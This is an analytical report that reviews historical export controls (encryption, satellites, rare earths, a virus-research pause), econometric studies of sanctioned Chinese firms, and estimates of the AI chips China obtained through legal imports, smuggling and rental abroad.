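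The controls may still have had some effect while they lasted. In a 1996 review, the National Academies counted reduced use of cryptography abroad as a benefit of the controls, to be weighed against the harm to American vendors. Nobody knows how quickly foreign users would have adopted strong encryption if American companies had been free to sell it to them.

### Satellites as munitions

In March 1999 the Department of Commerce handed export control of commercial communications satellites to the State Department, which put them on its Munitions List. Congress had ordered the change after critics accused American companies of passing sensitive technology to China, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Satellite makers then needed export licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also govern tanks and missiles.

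American makers lost a large part of the world market over the next decade, but the published figures disagree about how large.

| What the figure covers | US share before | US share after | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) | Via Satellite (2000) |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | CSIS, in Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) |
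| Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Aerospace industry association, in Issue Number One |
| Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) | CSIS, in Breaking Defense |

The periods in the second and third rows end only about a year apart, but American makers' share is twice as large in one as in the other. The two figures may measure different things.

Estimates of lost revenue vary even more. CSIS cites a study in which companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. This was 17% of American foreign sales in the sector but about 1% of total American space revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Breaking Defense. Issue Number One gives nearly the same amount, $20.8 billion, as a loss per year. That is very unlikely to be right, since satellite makers worldwide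 earned less than $10 billion in 1999. The figure is probably a ten-year total mistaken for an annual one.

The new rules arrived as world revenue from satellite manufacturing was falling from $11.8 billion in 1998. Several satellite telephone companies had also failed, which hurt the launch business. Even Clayton Mowry, the director of the Satellite Industry Association, who had reason to blame the rules, said it was impossible to attribute all of the losses to them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

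Individual orders are better evidence than market shares, because some buyers gave their reasons. The Space Review reports that in 2003 Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European maker Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for one satellite after tiring of the paperwork. Some European companies advertised their products as "ITAR-free". China, the country Congress was worried about, developed its own commercial satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. The rules may still have kept particular techniques from Chinese engineers, but we can't tell that from sales figures.

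In 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China. William Reinsch, who later doubted that allies would join the chip controls, had called the lost market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). His forecast is hard to test because SpaceX has since built thousands of satellites for its own network, changing the market that the old market-share figures described.

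### China's squeeze on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the disputed Senkaku islands, and Japan arrested the captain. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023), China then stopped rare-earth exports to Japan, which bought nearly 90% of its supply from China. Vekasi more cautiously refers to China's "purported" use of the metals, based on Japanese buyers' reports that they could not get shipments out.

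If Beijing wanted to make Japan release the captain, it succeeded. The ban lasted only two months, according to RUSI's *Japan’s Responses to China’s Supply Chain Dominance*, but Japan spent the next decade looking for other suppliers. It signed agreements with Mongolia, Australia and Vietnam and invested in Lynas, an Australian producer. By 2021 it had shifted nearly 30% of its rare earth import mix away from China, according to the Stimson Center. The United States reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 100% in 2010 to 80% in 2017–2020. The European Union, which had not been the target, still relied on China for 98% of its rare earths in late 2022.

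How far Japan has reduced its reliance on Chinese rare earths depends a good deal on how one counts imports. Knowledge at Wharton found that direct imports from China had fallen below 60% of Japan's total by 2012, but that most of the material arriving from elsewhere still originated in China. In January 2026 the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) put Japan's dependence at 60%. That month, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* (2026) put China's share of Japan's imports at 80%. If the 2012 and 2026 figures of about 60% are comparable, the headline share barely moved, even as Australian metal from Lynas replaced some of the Chinese metal arriving through other countries.

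New Chinese controls on seven medium and heavy rare earths, announced on 6 January, prompted the 2026 figures. China still has a near-monopoly on the heavy ones, so the World Economic Forum was premature in calling the problem "solved". At the time of the 2010 ban, Beijing was also limiting exports to other countries by quota, so the ban was not the only reason to diversify. Still, the difference between Japan and the European Union suggests that being the target of the ban mattered.

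### A pause in virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and in January 2012 the researchers and their colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The moratorium instead lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

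In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It planned to assess the risks, adopt a new policy and lift the pause in less than a year. Agency heads could exempt urgently needed work.

The US moratorium on funding high-risk virus research largely did what its makers intended, but it lasted 38 months. It stopped 21 projects, of which 10 later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review policy in December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the moratorium. By then, researchers on at least two projects had spent the money on other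 work, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

Only two of the frozen projects came back for the new review after the pause, and both were approved with changes. The lack of a rush of postponed experiments counts against the idea that every pause builds up an overhang, although a small field that depends on grants has little to stockpile.

*Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) describes the pause's side effects on people, drawing on the contractor Gryphon Scientific's interviews with 86 researchers, officials and others with a stake in the debate. Several postdoctoral researchers were strongly considering posts abroad. The manager of one high-containment laboratory said the share of her time spent training newcomers had fallen from 70% to about 5% since 2012. Some institutions read the definition so broadly that they probably stopped work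 the pause did not cover. In a separate informal poll of young scientists, more than a quarter said they were less likely to work on these viruses, 5% said they were more likely, and half had not changed their plans. The concern extended well beyond the 21 projects, although many interviewees had careers at stake and those considering posts abroad may not have taken them.

How much society lost from the pause depends on the value of the research. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that its promised benefits had yet to appear. The review that replaced the pause covered surprisingly few projects. Epstein counts four in seven years, yet in one survey 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might qualify. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most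 of the relevant work went unreviewed. In 2025 the government again moved to stop research it considered dangerous, and this time NIH (2025) refused to consider exceptions.

### How writers choose their precedents

People arguing about AI tend to pick precedents that support their conclusions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Hoover study of the Soviet case while arguing that chip controls cannot secure a lasting lead. The study does cast doubt on the controls, but the Soviet Union never caught up, so it is an odd example of a lead that did not last. An opinion article in Asia Times uses the same history to claim that CoCom, with better enforcement, kept the Soviet Union from importing the technology it needed. According to ChinaTalk's history, Chinese policy discussions focus on ChinCom, the system aimed at China.

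The choice of historical example often depends on whether the buyer could go elsewhere. Critics of controls can point to encryption and satellites, which foreign companies could also make, while supporters can point to the machines that the Soviets needed for submarine propellers and could not make as well themselves. Using either kind of case as the model for AI chips assumes an answer about substitutes that still has to be established. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people write less about controls that quietly worked or quietly did nothing. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing companies that a control affected with companies that it did not, for example under a 2007 American rule on dual-use exports to China.

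### What carries over to AI

Today's chip controls most resemble the earlier cases in how concentrated supply is. A few companies in the United States and allied countries make the most advanced chip tools, and Japan's experience with rare earths suggests that a determined buyer may need well over a decade to replace a dominant supplier. But China's chip programme is far larger than Japan's investment in Lynas, and Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet ministries were. Marks also attributes part of the Cold War controls' effectiveness to limited trade between the two blocs. China and the West trade heavily, which gives smugglers more routes and Beijing more ways to retaliate.

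A factory can make only so many chips or milling machines, but anyone who downloads model weights can copy them any number of times, as with encryption software.

AI is also developing faster than any of these technologies did. A two-year delay that would have made little difference to Soviet computing could cover several generations of AI models, so even a control that some people evaded might be useful. Slow policymaking also does more harm when the technology changes this quickly. If an AI pause overran from 12 months to 38, as the virus pause did, the resulting rules might be written for models that nobody used any more.

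The virus pause also relied on the government's power as a funder. It even put on hold previously approved proposals from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands. But Epstein points out that the policy never covered privately funded research, and that extending it to such research would have required new legislation or regulations. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so the US government could not pause it by withholding grants.

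## Statistical studies of firms and trade under export controls

Economists who compare firms affected by a control with similar firms that escaped it mostly use a method called difference-in-differences, which sets the change in one group against the change in the other over the same years:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that importers of a controlled part raise their research and development (R&D) spending from 10 to 18 million yuan, while importers of a similar uncontrolled part raise theirs from 10 to 14 million. The method attributes only 4 million of the first group's 8 million increase to the export control, because the second group's spending also rose by 4 million. This is correct if spending in both groups would have risen by 4 million without the control. Researchers can't observe this, so they check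 whether spending in the two groups moved in parallel before the rule. The check is useful, but it would miss a subsidy that began in the same year as the rule and favoured one group.

### Goods that narrowly escaped a 2007 rule

In June 2007 the US government issued what became known as the China Military Catch-All Rule. It covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An American exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer intended a military use. Many exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the military and avoided risky sales altogether.

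The draft rule had listed 77 categories of physical goods, but officials removed 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 categories that remained controlled before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. The study follows about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013, using customs records, patent filings and a national survey.

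Relative to the comparison firms, the rule cut affected firms' imports of controlled goods by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, so other countries did not make up the loss. The affected firms also increased their R&D spending by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Private firms drove the increase. The study included too few state-owned firms to conclude much about them.

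According to Liu and colleagues, critics had predicted this response by 2008, arguing that the rule would push China to adapt and innovate. They also expected China to buy the goods from other countries, which mostly did not happen.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The reported increases in patent applications were 65.1% for technologies related to the controlled goods, 41.6% for all other technologies, and 41.3% for the total, but a total cannot grow more slowly than both of its parts. This inconsistency probably comes from the mathematical transformation the economists applied because many firms file no patents in a given year. The chance of an affected firm filing any patent rose by 2.8 percentage points, which is a plainer result.

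The comparison group is a bigger worry, because officials did not remove the 18 categories at random. They gave most weight to military usefulness, then to the amount America exported, then to whether China could buy the item elsewhere. The goods that stayed on the list were therefore probably the ones the Chinese government most wanted to have made in China, with or without the controls. Affected firms also bought fewer controlled goods from countries other than the United States. The rule's limits on re-exports or a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency could explain some of that drop. Liu and colleagues found no sign that R&D or patenting was already diverging before 2007, and their results held when they allowed for each industry's tariffs and trade. Those checks reduce the worry, but they might miss a state programme that started around 2007.

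The study also used two other ways of choosing comparison firms. When each affected firm was paired with one of closely similar size, growth and research record, the patent results held, but the R&D increase was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The second method, which needs complete records for every firm, gave estimates of similar size, but the rise in total patents was not statistically significant. Only the rise in patents related to the controlled goods clearly held under both methods.

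Their most dramatic figure is a 361% rise in related patents among the Chinese companies that supplied controlled goods to affected firms. This amounts to an extra 0.07 patents per firm per year, on a base of about 0.02. The economists identified the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014 and assumed the same companies had been suppliers all along. A company that won its customer after 2007 by developing a replacement part would therefore count as an existing supplier, and including such companies would exaggerate the effect.

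### Companies on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted particular goods, the Entity List restricts exports to particular companies. Officials refuse licences by default for most Chinese companies on the list.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank found in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) that being added to the list reduced firms' innovation. They compared Chinese firms that the US added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. The listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when the study weighted patents by how often they were cited relative to others from the same year and field.

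The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Between 2002 and 2012, American collaborators contributed to about 6% of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained at home, but 33% of those they obtained through the American, European and international systems. Losing these partners therefore probably hurt the more valuable inventions most. After firms were added to the list, their work with Americans fell, their work with Europeans fell by less, and their work with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore increased.

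Cao and colleagues found that sanctioned firms that had never had American partners filed more patents overall, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. Among firms that did file in a given year, there was no significant change. The strongest patenters lost less than others, as did firms in sectors where China was already close to the American level.

Unlisted Chinese firms working in the same technologies as the sanctioned ones filed slightly fewer patents too. Some of them probably served as comparison firms in the main analysis, in which case the true loss was larger than 9.9%. The effect also differed along the chain of ideas, which Cao and colleagues traced through patent citations. Firms in fields that drew on the sanctioned technologies patented less, while firms in fields that supplied ideas to them patented a little more. (A line in the paper's conclusion has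 this the wrong way round.)

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending among companies that the United States added to its export control list. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022, and matched those added since 2018 with similar companies that were not. In the year a company was added, its total assets fell by about 6% and its government subsidies rose by about 23%.

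Hayakawa and Yang use the fall in assets to question earlier studies that found a rise in innovation, some of which measured R&D as a share of total assets. If a company has 100 million yuan of assets and spends 6 million on R&D, the share is 6%. If its assets fall to 94 million and it still spends 6 million, the share rises to almost 6.4%. But the 6% fall in assets disappeared when they used a different estimator, and a fall in assets cannot explain the increases in patent numbers that some of those studies reported.

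Companies whose licence applications US officials judged case by case built up inventories, probably because they expected tighter rules later, while companies facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies. Either the inventories or the subsidies could keep a laboratory running for a while, which would help explain why R&D did not change. Through the subsidies, the Chinese state bore some of the cost, possibly at the expense of other companies.

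Huawei, the best-known target, is not in this sample because its shares are not publicly traded. It spent 101.5 billion yuan on R&D in 2018, the year before it joined the list, and 161.5 billion in 2022. But its R&D spending had already grown by 70% in the three years to 2018, so the later increase may not be a response to the sanctions.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) covers a more recent period but measures finances rather than innovation. In it, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, estimate that being added to the list reduced firms' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average. They estimate that revenue fell by 35% after one year and 82% after five, but only firms added before 2020 had been on the list long enough to be included in the five-year figure. They found no significant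 change in solvency.

These estimates come from the 149 firms, out of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, that had enough financial records between 2012 and 2024. Firms needed at least three years of accounts after joining the list, which excluded any that collapsed quickly. This requirement nearly guarantees the finding that sanctioned firms stay solvent, and Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours survivors. The firms had about 640 employees on average before joining the list, so the results may not apply to much larger firms such as Huawei and SMIC.

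Such losses are hard to reconcile with the results for the companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, whose income did not change significantly. Hayakawa and Yang counted every traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, which would dilute any effect because the restrictions don't automatically extend to sister companies. They also looked mainly at the first year. Even so, dilution alone probably wouldn't make a first-year fall of 35% undetectable.

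### Why the innovation results differ

| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 controlled categories | Importers of 18 categories removed from the draft rule | 2000–2013 | R&D +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms added to the Entity List, 2013–2019 | Unlisted firms with similar patent histories | 2006–2021 | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
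| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies added since 2018 | Similar traded companies not on the list | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List | Firms not on the list, or not yet on it | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%; innovation not measured |

The type of rule explains much of the difference in results. A firm that lost access to some American components in 2007 could still buy everything else and work with American inventors. Its sales fell by only 3.4% relative to the comparison firms, so it had a reason to find a substitute and the money to look for one. A company on the Entity List can lose most of its American suppliers and research partners at the same time. If Albertson and colleagues are right about revenue, it may also have much less to spend. This fits the theoretical point that scarcity encourages research only until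 firms lack the resources to do it.

But studies of the Entity List also disagree with each other. Hayakawa and Yang report that Anwar and co-authors, using data from 1997 to 2021, and Shen and co-authors, using data from 2007 to 2020, found more innovation among sanctioned firms. Hu and co-authors, using data from 2013 to 2022, found that R&D rose relative to company size but patents barely changed. All three studies cover the same list as the World Bank study, so the type of rule cannot explain the disagreement.

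Selection may account for some of it. The US government lists companies it considers a threat, and these are often the ones advancing fastest. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed, and they criticise Hu and co-authors for not allowing for this. Comparing a fast-advancing company with an average one makes it easy to mistake a trend that began before the listing for a response to sanctions.

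Timing is a weaker explanation. China was much further behind in 2007, so research might have been easier then because firms could follow what others had already done. But the World Bank team found that sanctions did less damage in sectors where China had nearly caught up. That suggests China should have coped better with the later sanctions, when it was stronger, yet the largest gains in the table followed the oldest rule.

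The studies agree more on which firms do well. After the 2007 rule, firms that had patented before increased their patenting more than firms that hadn't. Among companies on the Entity List, the strongest patenters lost least. Whether sanctioned firms filed more or fewer patents also varied with American collaboration. Those without American partners filed more, as the importers did after 2007. Most of those importers probably had no American co-inventors to lose, which would make the two results compatible.

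Results can also depend on how a study measures innovation. A company can change its R&D spending within months, while a patent may follow years later. Hayakawa and Yang prefer spending for this reason, but extra spending to replace a lost component may not produce anything new. Patent counts don't account for quality, and weighting patents by citations could understate the quality of a sanctioned company's work, because foreign inventors might cite it less for unrelated reasons.

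These studies suggest that losing particular inputs can increase research at firms that remain financially healthy, and that cutting off a company's foreign collaborators reduces its output of good patents. They don't establish whether controls raise or lower innovation in China as a whole, because a subsidy that moves researchers from one Chinese company to another can look like a gain. They also provide little evidence about the AI chip rules of October 2022, because the three studies that measure innovation use data ending in 2022 or earlier, too soon to show how research responded.

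### Why more patents do not put a country at the frontier

To check that firms were not simply copying foreign technology, Liu and colleagues looked at patents that Chinese examiners had granted, since the law requires an invention to be new worldwide. Granted patents also rose. This makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how well the inventions performed, because an original but mediocre substitute for an American component may still deserve a patent.

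China's national figures show that the number of patents a country files can be a poor guide to their influence. According to Cao and colleagues, Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patent applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, of which only 120,000 were abroad. Their share of the most-cited 1% of patents granted through the American, European and international systems rose from 0.2% in 1998 to about 8% in 2020. That is impressive progress, but the large number of filings does not suggest that China led the world in important inventions.

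Much of the difficulty of making advanced chips doesn't show up in patent counts. A factory must produce the chips in large numbers, with few defects, at a price someone will pay. A company could double its chip patents and still be unable to do this.

A firm's R&D and patents can rise while its product gets worse, if the research goes into replacing a component it can no longer buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm loses access to a component of quality 10 and raises its research budget by half to develop one of quality 8. If it later reaches 12 while American firms stay at 10, the control has backfired, but if American firms have reached 15 by then, the firm is further behind than when it could buy the best component available. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research they measured led to lasting technological upgrading or higher productivity. Their affected firms had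 slightly lower sales and 5.7% less capital than they would otherwise have had, so the research doesn't appear to have been a clear commercial success by 2013.

### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The companies stopped selling to Chinese customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in politically aligned countries. Their combined stock-market value fell by $130 billion, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

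The study supports critics who warned in 2022 that controls would hurt American exporters, and it casts doubt on the idea that a supplier shut out of China can simply sell to someone else. According to Albertson and colleagues, the New York Fed economists found that American suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese buyers in general, including ones the controls did not name, and that Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers. American suppliers apparently had more trouble finding new customers than their Chinese customers had finding new suppliers.

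The $130 billion is a fall in companies' market value, not in their sales. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so the fall can include fears of further controls or Chinese retaliation, some of which may never come true. The losses may not apply to a chip designer that already has more orders than it can fill.

ITIF also argues that lost revenue slows American innovation, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a 2026 working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino for the European Commission, reports that Anwar and co-authors found less innovation among American suppliers of sanctioned Chinese companies. The World Bank team found no significant change in patenting among American firms in the affected technologies overall. However, American firms that had previously worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents, so cutting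 research ties seems to have done some harm to both sides.

### Who sold more to China

Bonnet and colleagues mainly studied trade. They used monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and chip-making equipment from January 2017 to August 2024, and looked at four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023. They tested whether exports of controlled products to China changed after each round, relative both to exports of the same products to other countries and to exports of uncontrolled chip products to China.

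American chip exports to China fell by 21.6%, a result that only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Among exports that continued, the estimated fall was larger, at 36%, and more certain. To give a sense of scale, the economists calculate the export tax that would have had the same effect. They divide the fall in trade by a standard estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price:

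equivalent tax = 21.6% ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%.

Using the 36% estimate raises the figure to about 7%. The average includes many ordinary chips that the US government was willing to let companies keep selling, so it seems small for a policy intended to deny China advanced chips.

Other countries' exports of chip-making equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. The average conceals large differences.

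| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −37.7% |

Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports to China, and their central estimate was a rise. If American sales held up, most of the extra equipment that Chinese factories bought from Europe and Japan added to American equipment rather than replacing it. Some of it may still have replaced American equipment, if American companies would have sold more without the controls.

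Stockpiling better explains the pattern in other countries' equipment exports, since Japan and the Netherlands were introducing their own controls on chip tools during 2023. The increase in these exports grew markedly about eight months after the American rules, and was much larger after the November 2023 round (74.2%) than after the October 2022 round (28%). The Dutch company ASML reportedly received more Chinese orders for the machines it could still export. If buyers were mostly making purchases early, exports should later have fallen below their normal level, but the data end in August 2024, too early to show whether they did.

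China was also building chip factories under a long-standing industrial policy. The method can remove a general rise in Chinese demand, but not a rise specific to the controlled products. Allowing for demand shifts in broader product groups reduced the estimated increase from 66.2% to about 37%, which was still statistically significant. European equipment exports to other destinations also began to decline in the second half of 2022. If manufacturers sent China machines that would have gone elsewhere, exports fell in the comparison group as they rose in the affected group, and the estimate counted the shift twice.

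The unilateral American rules did not stop China from acquiring chip-making equipment. China's total equipment imports rose, and in December 2023 they were nearly double those of a year earlier. Reinsch had doubted in 2022 that allies would go along, and he was partly right, since Japan and the Netherlands joined late. After the 2007 rule, by contrast, other countries did not make up for lost American sales. One possible reason for the difference is that European and Japanese toolmakers already made competitive machines, while some of the goods on the 2007 list had fewer foreign suppliers. Officials had considered foreign availability when choosing those goods.

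Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell, by 25.8% and 37.7% respectively. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry. For chips, how companies divide up production may matter as much as political alignment. A chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can reach China without appearing in American export figures. A chip smuggled into China may not appear in any country's figures as a sale to China.

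## Counts of the AI chips China obtained despite the controls

Trade statistics can't show how much compute China has, because they leave out chips that smugglers relabel and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts have to estimate the total from indictments, company records and surveys of data centres. The situation before the controls is clearer. Nvidia then held 90% of China's market for AI compute, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research group in San Francisco.

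### Each rule and what buyers did next

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange enough to comply and sold the redesigned chips in China as the A800 and H800. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that these chips were just as effective as the banned ones, and that Washington lost a year because of the oversight. He also mentioned reports that DeepSeek had acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls tightened.

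Officials rewrote the limits on 17 October 2023, and a companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chip-making equipment. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the 2023 changes also stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering Nvidia's best chips through overseas affiliates, and many turned to renting chips in South-East Asia. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

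In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials responded by questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*. When Washington began allowing licensed exports of the H200 to China in January 2026, it took a 25% cut of the sales. Exporters also had to show that American buyers would not face shortages, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Beijing told its AI companies to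 hold off on buying H200s in order to protect its own chip industry.

Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits, and used them for AI. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's import block would not apply. The Commerce Department returned all the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

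Smugglers supplied China with some of the restricted chips. One network replaced the labels on Nvidia AI chips with those of a made-up brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and South-East Asian intermediaries. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict shipments there. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The drop suggests that enforcement worked, though some of the chips may have stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent.

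Renting chips was legal because the Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) said chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending that much over the internet could have taken months.

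Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad had become a political problem by the summer of 2026. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. In August the Commerce Department was reviewing how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this review to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

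### What China withheld in return

China's retaliation went well beyond the minerals ban of December 2024. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, with extra scrutiny of exports for advanced chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule.

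ITIF predicted this kind of retaliation in 2023, and it succeeded in getting an American export control suspended. Chip controls were only part of the conflict, though. China imposed the April measures in response to tariffs, and those of January 2026 came during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan. The threat of further retaliation may still influence American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, lists worries about Chinese retaliation as one reason Washington probably won't commit fully to tougher controls.

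### China's compute by source

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. The measure probably flatters Chinese chips, which are weak in both. The sum is

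total = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + chips rented abroad.

ChinaTalk used this method to estimate about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. To check the result, one of its writers estimated how much compute China's AI users and developers need, without having seen the first number, and also arrived at 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk concedes that the second method involves much more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

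The Institute for Progress gives a higher figure for 2026, 4.6 million H100-equivalents, ServerNews reports. The Institute attributes 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and 22% to smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Legal imports and domestic chips make up the remaining 54%. If those shares apply to the 4.6 million, China rents about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and has smuggled in about 1 million.

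| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | About 1.9 million (implied) | Apparently not counted | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 24% | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth, or 1.2 million | No separate figure |

The newspaper gives no margin of error for the Institute's shares, but it must be wide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch estimated the real number at 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million more through legal purchases and domestic production. If that figure is right,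 smuggled chips made up between 19% and 57% of the total. The Institute's 22% is near the bottom of this range, though it is for a later year and includes rented chips in the total.

The Institute's forecast for 2027 is also hard to reconcile with its current figures. It expects China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents, with smuggled chips supplying 7%, or about 600,000. But if China has already smuggled in about 1 million, and the chips last for several years, the number should not fall that far. The two percentages may measure different things, with one covering all the chips in use and the other a single year's additions.

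Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One would expect smuggling to produce this gap, because smugglers have to hide restricted chips from Malaysian officials but have less reason to hide them from Chinese ones. Two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit.

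*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million chips, which is close to the Institute's figure. But newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be much higher.

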